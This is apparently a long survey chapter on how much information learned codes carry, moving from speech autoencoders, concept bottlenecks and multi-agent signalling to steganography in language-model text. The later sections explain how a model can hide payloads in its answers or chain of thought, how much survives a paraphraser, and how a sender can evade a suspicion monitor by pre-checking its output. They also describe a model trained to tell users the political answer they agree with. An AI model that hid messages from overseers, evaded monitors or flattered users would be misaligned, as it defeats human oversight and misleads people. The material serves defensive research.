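The experiments so far measured storage, document retrieval or compression, and none tested for hidden information. A bit limit restricts how much information a code can carry, but training determines which information it carries. In the 9-bit digit code, for example, identifying the digit takes only 3.3 bits, and the remaining capacity was used for stroke width and whatever else reduced the error.

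Speech researchers have measured unwanted content directly, because they often want a code that keeps the words and drops the speaker's identity. *AUTOVC* (2019) describes a system that converts one person's voice into another's. Its decoder receives a separate description of the speaker, so the code doesn't have to contain that information. The researchers varied the size of the code and trained a classifier to identify which of 40 speakers each code came from. Random guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

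| Code | Numbers per second | Reconstruction error | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 16 | 34.6 | 7.5% |
| Normal | 125 | 8.59 | 12.0% |
| Wide | 4,000 | 3.85 | 70.5% |

The normal code removed most of the speaker information and moderately increased reconstruction error. Narrowing the code further quadrupled the error, and the classifier still identified speakers at a rate above chance. The percentages may be somewhat high because the researchers tested the classifier on its own training data. The wide system also lacked one of the training penalties. On a set of 20 speakers, the speaker could be identified from the normal code 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 45.1 percent for a system trained to fool a speaker classifier. *VaSAB* (2023) adds that the best width differs between types of voice.

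Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders*, compared the three kinds of code on the same task. They trained separate networks to recover the speaker, the speaker's gender and the phonemes, or speech sounds, from each code. The networks could recover all three from a plain code with no noise or rounding. With the codebook version, accuracy fell to nearly zero for the speaker and to chance for gender, but the networks still predicted the phoneme correctly in more than half of the frames. Results for the variational code fell in between.

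The codebook version typically had 14 bits for each of 50 codes a second, or 700 bits a second. Naming one speaker among a thousand takes only 10 bits, so there was plenty of room for the speaker's identity. The identity probably disappeared because the decoder already had it, and repeating it would have used bits that could improve the reconstruction in other ways. The plain code could include it without that tradeoff. Training would put no comparable pressure on the codebook version to drop a payload that the decoder needs and cannot get elsewhere.

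The training objective may also favour information that the designer does not care about. *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026) examined four speech compressors and found that all kept much more information about sound than about meaning. In two of them, synonyms were often as far apart as unrelated words.

A small code is not necessarily readable. Chorowski and colleagues mapped each codebook entry to the phoneme it most often accompanied. This mapping was right for 58.6 percent of frames with 256 entries and 64.5 percent with 32,768, so a person using it to read the code would get more than a third of the frames wrong with either codebook.

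### Extra information in readable concepts

Concept bottleneck models are meant to solve the problem of readability. A bird classifier of this type might first score features such as "red wings" and then choose the species from the scores alone. But a score of 0.91 can signal something different from 0.93, although both mean "probably red". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

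I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

where C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it, and Y the final label. The score then tells the label predictor more than the feature itself could.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports this excess for four designs, averaged over concepts, with one training run each. It was 0.052 for the standard model and 0.108 for ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution, so built-in randomness did not prevent leakage. ECBM scored only 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image, so little information needs to pass through its concepts. Such figures also depend on the measuring tool. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) added known amounts of leakage to synthetic data and found that the stability of their estimates varied with the classifier.

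One remedy is to round each concept's value to yes or no, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an improvised bottleneck. Rounding limits each concept to one bit and removes any information encoded in the decimal places. A model could still output "yes" for red wings on a bird that has none if the false answer helped to identify the species.

### Noise on text embeddings

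Search engines represent passages as embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for passages with similar meanings. An attacker who obtains an embedding can often reconstruct much of the text. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), the researchers who demonstrated this attack argued that adding a little Gaussian noise to the embeddings would stop it without harming search much.

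Later attacks did better. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 roughly halved the recovery score but made the embeddings useless for search, while noise of 0.01 did not protect the text. Shannon's formula may explain the large difference. An embedding with 768 numbers and a vector length of 1 can carry up to about 1,460 bits under the weaker noise and about 68 under the stronger noise.

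*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) trained an attacker that had access only to noisy embeddings. The attacker learned to remove the noise and recovered text that the noise was supposed to protect. Some of the protection seen in earlier tests must therefore have come from using receivers that had not adapted to the noise. The embedding model had not adapted at all, and a sender trained together with a receiver that adapts could presumably get more information through.

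### Limits on reasoning steps

*GRIP* (2026) applies a noisy code to reasoning. At each step, the system compresses a verified piece of text into four numbers and adds noise with a variance of 1. If each number has a signal power of about 1, Shannon's formula gives a limit of 2 bits per step, and *GRIP* reports a limit of roughly 2 to 4 bits. These limits are calculated and are not measurements of hidden information.

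It also covers only one of the routes to the decoder. The decoder receives the question and the earlier reasoning steps in full, and *GRIP* estimates that this route has about a thousand times the capacity of the noisy one. Anything hidden in the wording of an earlier step would reach the decoder unchanged.

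## Agents that learn to signal through a noisy channel

Agents that invent their own signals often train with a much wider channel than they will use later, whereas an autoencoder usually trains with the same code it will use later. Suppose two agents share a reward and one may send the other a single bit at each step. One-bit messages block gradients for the same reason that rounded labels did, so researchers often let the agents exchange real numbers during training and reduce each number to one bit afterwards.

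During training, agents with a continuous channel can give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 different meanings. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that such a channel turns the agents into a single large network and in effect gives each one access to the other's internal state. Agents that exploit the extra precision are over-encoding. Their code stops working when the channel is reduced to one bit, because the finer distinctions are lost. Measuring the resulting drop in reward is a test for over-encoding, much like the palette rounding that Bashkirova and colleagues applied to generated maps.

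### Noise in training, a threshold in use

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used noise to discourage over-encoding. In their method, DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), each agent's network outputs an action and a number m for the other agents. During training, m passes through a "discretise/regularise unit", which adds Gaussian noise n with standard deviation σ and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

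m̂ = Logistic(m + n), where Logistic(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y))

After training, the unit drops the noise and applies a threshold. It outputs 1 if m is above 0 and 0 otherwise.

As with Salakhutdinov and Hinton's noisy code units, agents do best by sending strongly positive or negative numbers, which the threshold barely changes.

In one test task, based on a riddle, a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner each day to a room with a light switch, the prisoners' only means of communication. The prisoner in the room may announce that everyone has been there. The group scores 1 if this is true, −1 if it is false, and 0 if nobody makes the announcement in time. With three prisoners, DIAL found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. After the second day, the switch showed whether one or two prisoners had visited. The values of m clustered around a single centre when the agents trained without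 noise, but split into two groups when they trained with it.

In another task, multi-step MNIST, two agents each see a handwritten digit and must name the other's digit. Each sends one bit per step for five steps, but the last message arrives too late to help. That leaves four useful bits, just enough for the 3.3 needed to identify a digit. With σ at 0.5, the agents learned a binary code for the digits and reached optimal performance. Agents that learned their messages by trial and error, without gradients passing through the channel, failed.

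### How many values get through

Foerster and colleagues estimated how many values of m a receiver can tell apart. The logistic function rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as its input goes from −4.6 to 4.6, a usable range that they round to 10. They require values to be six standard deviations apart, or 12 when σ is 2.

They first conclude that "only two bits" fit in this range, and later that the channel carries one bit. The first phrase must mean two values, which carry one bit. Two bits would require four values spaced 12 apart, a range of 36. Even two values fit only approximately. Placed at the ends of the range, they are five standard deviations apart, and a receiver that divides the range in the middle errs about 0.6 percent of the time.

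Better coding across many messages would not make two bits per message possible either. If m stays between −5 and 5, its power is at most 25, so the limit from Shannon's formula is ½ log₂(1 + 25/4) = 1.4 bits per message. When σ is 0.5, the required distance between values shrinks to 3, so four values fit and each message can carry two bits. The Shannon limit rises to 3.3 bits.

A finer estimate uses the distribution of the messages that leave the unit. Before the squeezing, the noisy value y follows a bell curve centred on m. Since y = ln(m̂/(1 − m̂)), a small change in m̂ corresponds to a change in y that is 1/(m̂(1 − m̂)) times as large. Multiplying the bell curve by this factor gives the density

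p(m̂|m) = 1 / (σ√(2π) m̂(1 − m̂)) × exp(−(ln(m̂/(1 − m̂)) − m)² / (2σ²))

The published formula appears to contain two errors. Its logarithm has the wrong sign, which gives m the messages that belong to −m. Its exponent also lacks a factor of 2, which is equivalent to making the noise weaker by a factor of √2. The sign error does not affect how many values fit. Correcting the exponent makes the noise stronger, which should if anything leave room for fewer values.

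Foerster and colleagues count two values of m as distinguishable if their likely outputs, those with a density above 0.1, do not overlap. By this measure, only two values remain once σ exceeds 2. The count depends on the receiver being unable to tell an output of 0.999 from 0.9999. As with Salakhutdinov and Hinton's units, a more precise receiver could distinguish many more values.

### The noise needed depends on the incentive

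Foerster and colleagues also measured over-encoding directly. In multi-step MNIST they varied σ from 0 to 2 and the number of steps from two to five, with three runs for each setting. They then divided the reward in the final test, which used one-bit messages, by the reward during training. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the agents had relied on distinctions that the threshold removes.

With σ at 0.5, the ratio was about 0.7 with two steps and above 1 with five. In both cases the agents could distinguish roughly four values per message despite the noise, but using all four would increase the reward much more with two steps. There, an agent that receives one bit about a digit can be right for at most two digits out of ten, while four distinguishable values would raise this to four. With five steps, the agents can identify every digit from four one-bit messages, so extra values bring no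 more reward. Sending large positive and negative numbers is then the simplest way to avoid errors from noise.

The agents did not learn to use the channel as a single bit without noise, but with enough noise they always did, even when over-encoding would have increased their training reward. At intermediate levels, noise only had to make one-bit signals the easier option, not eliminate the spare capacity. This was less difficult when the permitted bits were enough for the task. A noise level that works on one task may therefore fail on another where over-encoding increases reward more.

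The ratio does not measure information in bits. It can also be misleading, because a pair of agents that communicates equally badly in training and in the test still gets a ratio near 1.

### What the noise costs

Foerster and colleagues found noise essential for successful training, but later comparisons are more mixed. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) compares DIAL's unit with alternatives. One of them, the straight-through estimator, applies the threshold during training without noise and handles gradients as Löhdefink and Fingscheidt did with their rounded labels. Another, a new hybrid, adds noise and then applies the threshold, so the receiver gets bits from the start of training.

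The table shows average rewards over five runs, and higher is better. In the comparison task, five agents each receive one of 256 possible numbers and must determine whether all five numbers match. In the task with flipped bits, ten agents do the same with two possible numbers. In the guiding tasks, a speaker tells one or more listeners which landmark to go to.

| Task | Straight-through, no noise | DIAL's unit | Hybrid |
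|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing numbers (maximum 5) | 4.97 | 4.60 | 4.67 |
| Comparing with flipped bits (maximum 10) | 5.14 | 9.90 | 9.91 |
| Guiding one listener | −23.5 | −13.1 | −13.3 |
| Guiding several listeners | −26.8 | −29.3 | −19.5 |

Noise slowed learning in the first task. The agents without noise came close to the maximum after 5,000 training iterations, while the agents with noise only began to improve after 15,000 and needed more than 60,000 to reach their best performance. The delay occurred because the average size of m had to grow to about 1.8 with DIAL's unit before the agents could communicate reliably, whereas it stayed below 0.5 without noise.

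In the guiding tasks, the noise-free method did worse than the hybrid, and some of its runs failed. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise helps agents explore different ways of communicating. DIAL's unit also failed in some runs with several listeners, where agents can score about −30 without communicating. The hybrid was the only method that did not fail on any task. An earlier comparison, *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also found that no method was best everywhere.

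The task with flipped bits is the most relevant to a defender. Each agent had to report one bit using a three-bit message, and half the time the channel flipped one of the message's bits at random. The channel's capacity was about 1.2 bits per message. Agents trained with noise learned an error-correcting code. They chose two messages different enough that the receiver could tell them apart after any single flip, and they scored almost the maximum. Agents trained without noise sent the same message for both values of the bit and scored about as well as guessing. Noise during training can help a sender and receiver find a code that survives bit flips.

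### Rounding that acts like noise

Rounding a signal can be equivalent to adding noise to it. In dithered quantization, the sender adds a random number ε to its signal z before rounding, and the receiver subtracts the same ε afterwards. The number ε is drawn uniformly between −δ/2 and δ/2, where δ is the size of the rounding step. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains that both sides can know ε if they run the same random number generator from the same seed.

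With a rounding step of 1, plain rounding always turns a signal of 0.3 into 0. If ε is 0.1, the sum of 0.4 rounds to 0, and subtracting ε leaves the receiver with −0.1. If ε is 0.4, the sum of 0.7 rounds to 1, and the receiver ends up with 0.6.

The receiver's error equals the rounding error of z + ε. This sum is spread evenly over a stretch exactly one step long, so it is equally likely to fall at any position relative to the nearest rounding boundary, wherever the stretch begins. The error is therefore uniform between −δ/2 and δ/2 and independent of z. The receiver gets

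ẑ = z + e

where e is ordinary uniform noise. A slight change in z changes ẑ by the same amount, so gradients can pass through even though the agents exchange only whole numbers.

*Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026) shows that the entropy of the rounded message, for a receiver who knows ε, equals the information that gets through the matching uniform-noise channel.

This equivalence removes one advantage of plain rounding. In the earlier example, rounding to multiples of 8 turned brightness levels 120 and 121 into 120 and destroyed a bit hidden in the difference. With dither that the receiver can subtract, the bit gets through one time in eight, or 0.125 bits per pixel. *Nested Dithered Quantization for Communication Reduction in Distributed Training* (2019) notes that the error may depend on the signal if the receiver does not subtract the dither. Without subtraction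 in this example, 120 would always stay 120, while 121 would become 128 one time in eight. The receiver would get only about 0.07 bits per pixel, so a defender who dithers should keep the random numbers secret.

The agents' designers share the random numbers because they want the message to arrive. *Communication learning via backpropagation in discrete channels with unknown noise* (Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues, 2020) used such a scheme for robots that had to find paths or search an area together. The robots learned about as fast and performed about as well as they did with real-valued messages. In a separate supervised task, *Discrete Communication Learning via Backpropagation on Bandwidth-Limited Communication Networks* (Freed, 2020) matched the accuracy of 32-bit messages with up to 34 times fewer bits.

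### Paying for precision

Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Say and How Precisely*, extended the method so that agents learn how precise each message should be. Large signals round to large whole numbers, which take more bits to write down, so training adds a penalty for each number sent:

log₂(2|z|/δ + 1)

This is an approximate upper bound on the average message length.

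In a small test, a speaker told a listener which of six squares on a grid was the goal. Some goals were much more common than others, and an ideal code would have needed 1.81 bits on average. With a moderate penalty on signal size, the agents always succeeded, but they used 4.75 bits on average, ranging from 0.25 for the most common goal to 16 for the rarest. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the excess partly to the penalty, which does not depend on how often the agent sends a signal, and partly to lack of practice with rare goals.

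With a very weak penalty, the agents sent about 110 bits per episode, roughly 60 times what the task required. A stronger penalty reduced this to 90 bits without causing any failures. The strongest penalty left only a few bits, but the success rate fell to 55 percent. Nobody examined what the surplus bits contained, and they may have been redundant. Still, they show how much room for hidden information can remain when a system's task performance looks perfect.

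The method also worked in larger simulations of traffic, pursuit and football. In four existing communication systems, it cut the number of bits by one to five orders of magnitude compared with 32-bit numbers. Success rates mostly stayed about the same or improved, though some combinations got worse and the results varied widely between runs. The reduction suggests that most of the precision in the original messages was unnecessary for the task.

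A long message can carry a lot of information even if each number in it is coarsely rounded. In *Emergent Quantized Communication* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2022), a sender described one of 10,000 artificial objects so that a receiver could pick it out, which takes 13.3 bits. The main setup rounded 100 numbers to ten levels each, so a message could carry up to 332 bits, and performance matched that of unrounded messages. Even 50 numbers rounded to two levels each were enough for nearly perfect accuracy when the agents trained with the rounding.

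A much narrower channel in the same study, which allowed a single symbol out of 100 (6.6 bits), did limit the agents. The sender used only 58 different messages for 1,000 objects, and accuracy fell sharply as the number of candidates grew. Some of that loss may come from the training method, which also performed poorly in a version with enough capacity. Carmeli and colleagues found that message length mattered more than the number of levels, so a defender who makes the rounding coarser without shortening the messages may achieve very little.

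### Scrambling the agents' conventions

A defender can also target the agreement between sender and receiver about what each symbol means. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, did this to help agents communicate with partners they had never met. In their game, a teacher and a student first see the same three items one after another, and the teacher sends one of five symbols for each. Then only the teacher sees one of the items again and sends a symbol, and the student must guess the item from that symbol.

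Agents trained through self-play always succeeded when paired with themselves, but they were right only 39 percent of the time with agents they had not trained with, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. They had ignored the demonstration and settled on a fixed private code. These codes formed even though the channel had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

Cope and Schoots then randomly relabelled the five symbols at the start of each episode, so the student could not rely on a fixed code and had to learn the meanings from the demonstration. Accuracy with unfamiliar partners rose to 96 percent. Another method replaced each symbol with a random one 30 percent of the time and added training penalties that encouraged consistent use of the code within an episode. It reached 98 percent, but replacing every symbol lowered accuracy to 49 percent because the teacher never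 learned to construct a clear code.

The main drawback of relabelling was that it made training harder. The agents took longer to learn as the number of relabelled symbols grew, and they needed a special training schedule to learn reliably. The teacher could also keep its own fixed habits, since relabelling only prevented the student from relying on them.

Relabelling does not remove all hidden information, because it preserves repetition. Four symbols chosen freely from five can carry 9.3 bits. After an unknown relabelling, the receiver can still see which symbols are the same. There are 15 such patterns, which can carry 3.9 bits. Two agents could agree on one meaning for "same, same, different, different" and another for "all different".

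### Noise and the structure of a code

Some researchers hoped noise would also make codes easier to interpret. Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, studied signals for objects that vary in features such as shape and colour. They call a code compositional if each symbol depends on one feature, so changing an object's colour changes only the colour symbol.

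A small example shows why noise can favour such codes. There are two shapes, two colours and two symbols, a and b, and the channel changes each symbol with probability ε.

| Object | Compositional code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | aa | aa |
| Red circle | ba | bb |
| Green square | ab | ab |
| Green circle | bb | ba |

In the compositional code, each changed symbol makes one feature wrong, so the average number of wrong features is 2ε. In the scrambled code, changing the first symbol of "aa" turns a red square into a green circle, which makes both features wrong. The average is 3ε − 2ε². When ε is 0.1, that is 0.28, compared with 0.20 for the compositional code. Without noise, both codes work perfectly, so the training objective favors neither.

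Kuciński and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a code minimizes the expected penalty exactly when it is compositional. Each feature must have as many values as there are symbols, messages must have one symbol per feature, and the penalty must grow with the number of wrong features. The noise must also be weak enough that a symbol is more likely to stay the same than to become any particular other symbol.

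The experiments used images of objects in four shapes and four colours. The main measure was how closely differences between messages matched differences between objects. A perfect match scores 1, and a random code scores at most about 0.2. Agents scored 0.79 without noise and 0.87 when ε was 0.1. Stronger noise lowered the score, and accuracy fell faster and faster as noise increased. The best noise level changed with the number of available symbols.

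The structure of the codes depended on the training penalty and did not necessarily match human concepts. When the researchers replaced "shape" and "colour" in the penalty with arbitrary mixtures of the two, the codes became compositional in those mixtures, so a person looking for a colour symbol would not have found one. Codes sent through limited channels can be just as hard to interpret. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that learned to signal about photographs of some 500 kinds of object and could signal almost as well about blobs of random noise. Their symbols probably tracked shallow visual properties rather than the kinds of object.

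Kuciński and colleagues also warn that in less restricted settings noise might favour error-correcting codes without this structure. The agents in the flipped-bits task learned a code of this general type, though they had only one bit to report and so no separate features to encode.

These agents had no reason to hide anything. They shared a reward, the message was their official means of communication, and they had no discriminator or human reader to satisfy. A sender in DIAL can overcome noise by sending larger numbers, and the designer wants this because large numbers survive the threshold. A map-making network that strengthened its signal in the same way would risk leaving visible marks. DIAL's designers also knew how many bits they wanted to allow and could enforce that limit after training by applying the threshold, whatever code the agents had learned. A defender who adds noise to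 a map or a written argument can't apply such a threshold, because the useful content passes through the same channel.

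## Planted codes in text: how many bits a paraphraser removes

It is hard to tell how much hidden information a paraphraser removes from a chain of thought, because nobody knows what information is hidden there, if any. Researchers therefore plant some themselves. They have a model hide a random string of bits in its answer to a question, a paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a decoder tries to recover the string. Because the researchers know the original string, they can measure how much of it survived.

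Roger and Greenblatt used this design to estimate the most information a model could hide. They built the strongest codes they could, using programs that could call language models as often as needed. If no model can devise a better code on its own, no model can get more information past the paraphraser than these codes did.

They also had a judge score the answers before and after paraphrasing, because training would select against a sender whose hidden message spoiled its answers, and a paraphraser that ruins good answers is useless as a defence.

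### What a few hidden bits can do

Roger and Greenblatt first showed that a hidden code can help a model with its task. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give whichever political answer the user would agree with. The user's biography gave a birth year and an opinion of the president elected when the user was a certain age, so the model had to work out the election year before it could infer the user's politics. When it had to answer directly, it matched the user's views 54 percent of the time, little better than guessing.

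Another version learned to begin its answer with one of 18 bland opening sentences, one for each possible election year, and matched the user's views 80 percent of the time. Models that began with a randomly chosen opening did no better than those that answered directly, so the benefit came from the code, not the extra words. Two of the six training runs failed to learn the code accurately. The researchers supplied the code in 2,000 examples, so the experiment shows that a model can use a code but not that it would invent one.

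A choice among 18 sentences can carry log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits. The final answer depended on only one bit, whether the user was liberal or conservative.

### A weaker model as the paraphraser

The main tests used 256 requests from AlpacaEval, a varied collection of instructions for chatbots, and 254 mathematics questions from AQUA-RAT. Open-ended requests leave a writer more free choices than worked solutions do. In most tests GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them. This setup imitates a developer who trusts only an older model not to understand the code and pass it on.

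The plain paraphraser was told to change the format and phrasing but keep all the information. A "context-aware" version also received the question and was told to keep only what was relevant to answering it. The difference matters when a payload is hidden in an irrelevant remark, because a faithful paraphrase would preserve the remark.

The planted codes were of three types. Some adapted watermarking methods, which slightly shift the probabilities of words. Others tied the payload to a prescribed opening or an irrelevant detail. In the third type, the model could use any method to hide a 30-bit payload, and a copy of the model tried to recover it.

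### Counting the bits

Suppose the payload has *n* bits and the decoder recovers it perfectly in a fraction *f* of the answers. Roger and Greenblatt treat every other case as a complete failure, in which the decoder is equally likely to output any of the 2ⁿ − 1 wrong strings. The information that gets through is then

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The last two terms give the uncertainty about the payload that remains after decoding. If the decoder recovers a 30-bit payload 5 percent of the time, this gives

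30 − 0.22 − 28.57 ≈ 1.2 bits per answer

Multiplying 30 by 0.05 would give 1.5 bits. The formula gives less because nobody can tell which of the decoder's outputs are correct.

This estimate ignores near misses. If a paraphraser flipped exactly one randomly chosen bit of every 30-bit payload, the decoder would never recover a whole payload and the estimate would be zero, even though 30 − log₂ 30, or about 25 bits, would get through. Roger and Greenblatt therefore tried two other formulas that give credit for partly correct strings, and their results changed little. One of these formulas drastically underestimates the capacity of some codes, and the other gives 0.1 bits even for random guesses.

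### What got through and what it cost

Before paraphrasing, some codes carried several bits per answer without noticeably lowering the answer's quality. Paraphrasing almost always cut this to less than 2 bits. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to the mathematics questions averaged 748 bytes, so 2 bits per answer is roughly 3 bits per kilobyte. Only the codes that damaged the answers most still carried more than 1 bit, and training would probably select against those.

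The mathematics answers of Llama2-7B-Chat, the model used for the watermark codes, had an average entropy of 521 bits. Two bits is less than half a percent of that.

How much paraphrasing lowered answer quality depended on the task. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judged how often an answer was better than a reference answer, paraphrasing lowered the score by 8 percent even when the answers contained no payload. On AQUA-RAT, the loss was very small compared with the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The paraphraser also did more than solve the problems again, because fresh reasoning written by GPT-3.5-Turbo to go with GPT-4's final answer scored worse than a context-aware paraphrase of GPT-4's own reasoning.

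On AQUA-RAT, however, the judge assessed only how good the reasoning looked and ignored whether the final answer was correct. This matters because paraphrasing can change the answer. In one published example, the original solution to a question about playing cards multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20, while the paraphrase gets 1/208. The paraphraser was supposed to preserve the conclusion but corrected the multiplication instead, and neither number answers the question correctly.

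At October 2023 prices, paraphrasing GPT-4's output with GPT-3.5-Turbo added about 5 percent to the cost. It also added about 50 percent to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

### Payloads that the paraphraser misses

Some of the codes put the payload in plain view as a made-up detail. A paraphraser that recognizes the detail as a payload can delete it, but one that takes it for real content will copy it exactly. Suppose the paraphraser and the decoder each spot the payload in a fraction *q* of the answers, and that their successes are independent. The payload gets through when the decoder spots it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the average is

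n × q × (1 − q) bits per answer

With a 30-bit payload, this is 7.5 bits when *q* is 0.5 and 2.7 bits when *q* is 0.9. A longer payload can offset a better paraphraser. If both sides spot 99 percent of payloads but each payload has 300 bits, about 3 bits still get through.

Real paraphrasers and decoders may not fit these assumptions. If they are similar models that overlook the same payloads, the decoder recovers less hidden information. It recovers more if it is better than the paraphraser at spotting payloads, which is likely when it has been told to look for one.

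Roger and Greenblatt countered planted codes by having GPT-3.5-Turbo rate how suspicious each answer looked and penalizing high ratings. A sender can run the same check first and replace any suspicious answer with an innocuous one. A code that did this still got an average of 2 bits per answer past the paraphraser, with no penalty for suspicion and only a small loss of quality.

Even at 3 bits per kilobyte, 100 kilobytes of text can carry 300 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key if the sender spreads the key over the whole text with a good enough code. Roger and Greenblatt conclude that such a low rate makes encoded reasoning mostly useless. That seems right for calculations with many intermediate results, but less right for their political example, where one bit determined the answer.

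### Stronger codes since 2023

An upper estimate of this kind rises whenever someone builds a better code. In *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, Shportko (2026) applied Roger and Greenblatt's formula to a code that hides 3 bits per sentence in the associations of its words. A Claude model decoded 95.7 percent of the sentences correctly before paraphrasing and 54.8 percent afterwards, while guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. Shportko estimates the capacity at about 39 bits per kilobyte before paraphrasing and about 14 after.

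These are rough figures from a small study in which one family of models did the encoding, paraphrasing and decoding. Still, 14 bits per kilobyte is more than four times Roger and Greenblatt's figure. The code probably survives so well because it changes the sentences' meaning as well as their wording.

Some watermarks carry a message, such as a user's identity. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tested 32-bit messages under paraphrasing by GPT-5-mini and reports that, for every scheme, the share of correctly recovered bits fell almost to the 50 percent expected from guessing. *MirrorMark* (2026) also found poor message recovery after paraphrasing, although some evidence of a watermark remained.

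In *HiMark* (2026), the decoder recovered 90 percent of the bits of a 32-bit message after DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, had rewritten 300-token texts. Three rival schemes recovered between 50 and 53 percent. When people revised the texts by hand to remove the watermark but keep the meaning, the decoder still recovered 87 percent.

Knowing each bit with 90 percent accuracy leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per bit, as with the bent coin described earlier. If the messages are random, at least 32 × 0.53, or about 17 bits, got through in a little over a kilobyte of text. Counting only perfect recoveries would miss most of this information. If the errors are independent, all 32 bits are right in only about 3 percent of texts, and Roger and Greenblatt's main formula gives 0.9 bits.

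The watermark studies used different paraphrasers and allowed different amounts of damage to the text, so their results can't be used to rank the schemes fairly. But they show that the figure of 3 bits per kilobyte applies to particular codes and a particular paraphraser, and is not a general upper limit.

### Choices that a weaker model cannot replace

Better instructions cannot remove every payload, because a trusted paraphraser has to be weaker than the model whose text it rewrites. Roger and Greenblatt distinguish limits on what the paraphraser can write from limits on what it can understand. It may realize that the example a text uses to illustrate an abstract idea could carry a message, yet be unable to come up with another that works as well. A large prime number chosen for a cryptographic program is a more extreme case of the same problem.

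A paraphraser often doesn't understand computer code well enough to remove the bits hidden in it. Two successive function calls may work equally well in either order, so their order can encode one hidden bit. Telling whether they can be swapped safely can require deep knowledge of the whole program. A cautious paraphraser will keep the original order, which preserves the bit.

Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing text that is hard to paraphrase. An evaluator could favour standard examples, such as the first one in the relevant Wikipedia article, or prime numbers from a common cryptographic library. It could also enforce coding rules that leave fewer optional choices. Requiring a fixed example prevents the choice from carrying hidden information, but also prevents writers from picking a better one. In *Hand and Brain*, Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues confirmed that paraphrasing leaves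 hidden messages in such choices intact. In a synthetic mathematics test, having a trusted model override the choices cut the hidden channel's capacity from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision.

The problem will grow if the most capable models pull further ahead of the best model that developers trust. A paraphraser two generations behind might misinterpret much of the text it rewrites and lower the text's quality. Even a capable paraphraser is poorly suited to poetry or other work whose exact wording matters.

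### Making a code readable

A paraphraser can also help by translating a hidden code into plain language. Anwar and colleagues measure this by comparing how much a text helps two models make a decision. One is the receiver, which can read the code. The other, called the Sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that has not learned it. For each model, the usable information I is its accuracy with the text minus its accuracy without it. The "steganographic gap", expressed as a share of what the receiver gains, is

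1 − I(Sentinel) / I(receiver)

A gap of 0 means that the text helps both models equally. A gap of 1 means that only the receiver benefits.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on a coin puzzle. A model is told only whether each flip landed on the same side as the previous one, and it has to work out the final side. They trained one model to write its reasoning with code words for heads and tails. The Sentinel had learned the same puzzle without code words.

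A paraphrase can narrow the gap between a text's usefulness to the receiver and its usefulness to the Sentinel by lowering the first or raising the second. To encourage paraphrases that help the Sentinel, the researchers trained a small paraphraser with a reward for narrowing the gap and a penalty whenever the receiver lost a correct answer. A comparison paraphraser had the penalty but no reward for narrowing the gap. The table gives gains in percentage points of accuracy.

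| Paraphraser | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 3.5 | 0.93 |
| Trained to protect the receiver's accuracy | 51.2 | 4.5 | 0.91 |
| Also trained to narrow the gap | 51.1 | 48.0 | 0.06 |

In the published samples, the comparison paraphraser copied the reasoning almost word for word, which is the easiest way to protect the receiver's accuracy. The paraphraser trained to narrow the gap replaced the code words with "heads" and "tails". The replacement helps a defender who wants to read a model's reasoning without making the model worse, but it does not stop a leak, because the receiver gets as much from the text as before.

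The code was also easy to break because it had only four code words with fixed meanings, and the paraphraser's instructions warned that the text might contain such words. Nobody has shown that the same training would work against a code spread thinly over a long text.

The gap also depends on the choice of Sentinel. In another experiment, a version of GPT-4.1 learned to reason in a simple cipher. In the final round of training, the gap was 0.20 with an ordinary GPT-4.1 as Sentinel but 1.00 with the more advanced GPT-5. The larger gap is partly due to GPT-5 often returning an empty answer when given enciphered text. The gap also doesn't measure the number of hidden bits, since a single bit that decides the task can produce a large gap, while a long payload irrelevant to the task produces none.

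### Rewriting that loses facts

Anwar and colleagues also compared a mild and an aggressive paraphraser on six planted codes. A model summarized a loan application and then, in a separate step, used only the summary to decide whether to accept the application. In this artificial data, the applicant's nationality always determined the correct decision, while the financial facts predicted it only about 70 percent of the time. The researchers trained the model to hide the nationality, a single bit, in the summary's layout, wording or content. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

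| Location of the code | Not paraphrased | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, code A | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Layout, code B | 100 | 96 | 74 |
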